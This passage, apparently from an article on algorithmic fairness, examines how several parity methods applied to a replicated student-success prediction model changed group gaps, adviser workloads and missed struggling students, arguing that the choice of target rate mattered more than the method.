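Two methods widened the gap from 16 points to 20 or more. Both require the user to specify which group is disadvantaged, and in the researchers' versions this was the smallest group. That was international students, who already had the higher rate. When the researchers instead specified the group with the lowest rate, the reject-option method narrowed the gap to 8.6 points, while the bias-mitigation method changed nothing.

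This mistake cannot occur with RTO or sorting. Both move each group's rate up or down towards the target rate, so nobody has to specify which group is disadvantaged.

It is debatable whether the two methods helped international students. A prediction of success takes a student off the advisers' list. The bias-mitigation method removed 706 international students from that list, and the share of struggling international students whom the system missed rose from 56% to 77%. The college would first have to decide whether a place on the list is a benefit or a stigma, because a parity constraint treats both the same. The study's figures also imply that about 66% of domestic students and 84% of international students succeed, so equal rates of predicted success would direct some help away from domestic students, who fail more often.

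The last method in the table, the closest to RTO, sets a separate cut-off for each group so that both reach a common rate. It reduced the gap to 3.4 points, but it also put more than half of all students on the advisers' list, far more than the advisers could contact. The researchers present this as parity achieved by equalising harm. Most of the harm came from their target of 50%, since the replica had originally predicted success for 82% of students. With a target of 82%, the same method would have kept the list at its original length and changed about 3,300 predictions instead of 15,485. As in the lending examples, the choice of target rate mattered more than the method of finding the cut-offs.

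Very small groups caused a different problem. For gender, the researchers required true positive rates within 5 points of each other. Women (96.6%) and men (93.1%) already met this limit. Students of unknown gender had a rate of 66.7%, but the test set contained only 42 of them. The percentages imply that just 18 of those succeeded and that the gap amounted to six students. The bias-score method changed 4,842 predictions to satisfy the constraint, apparently just to close this gap. As a result, the share of struggling students whom the system missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men.
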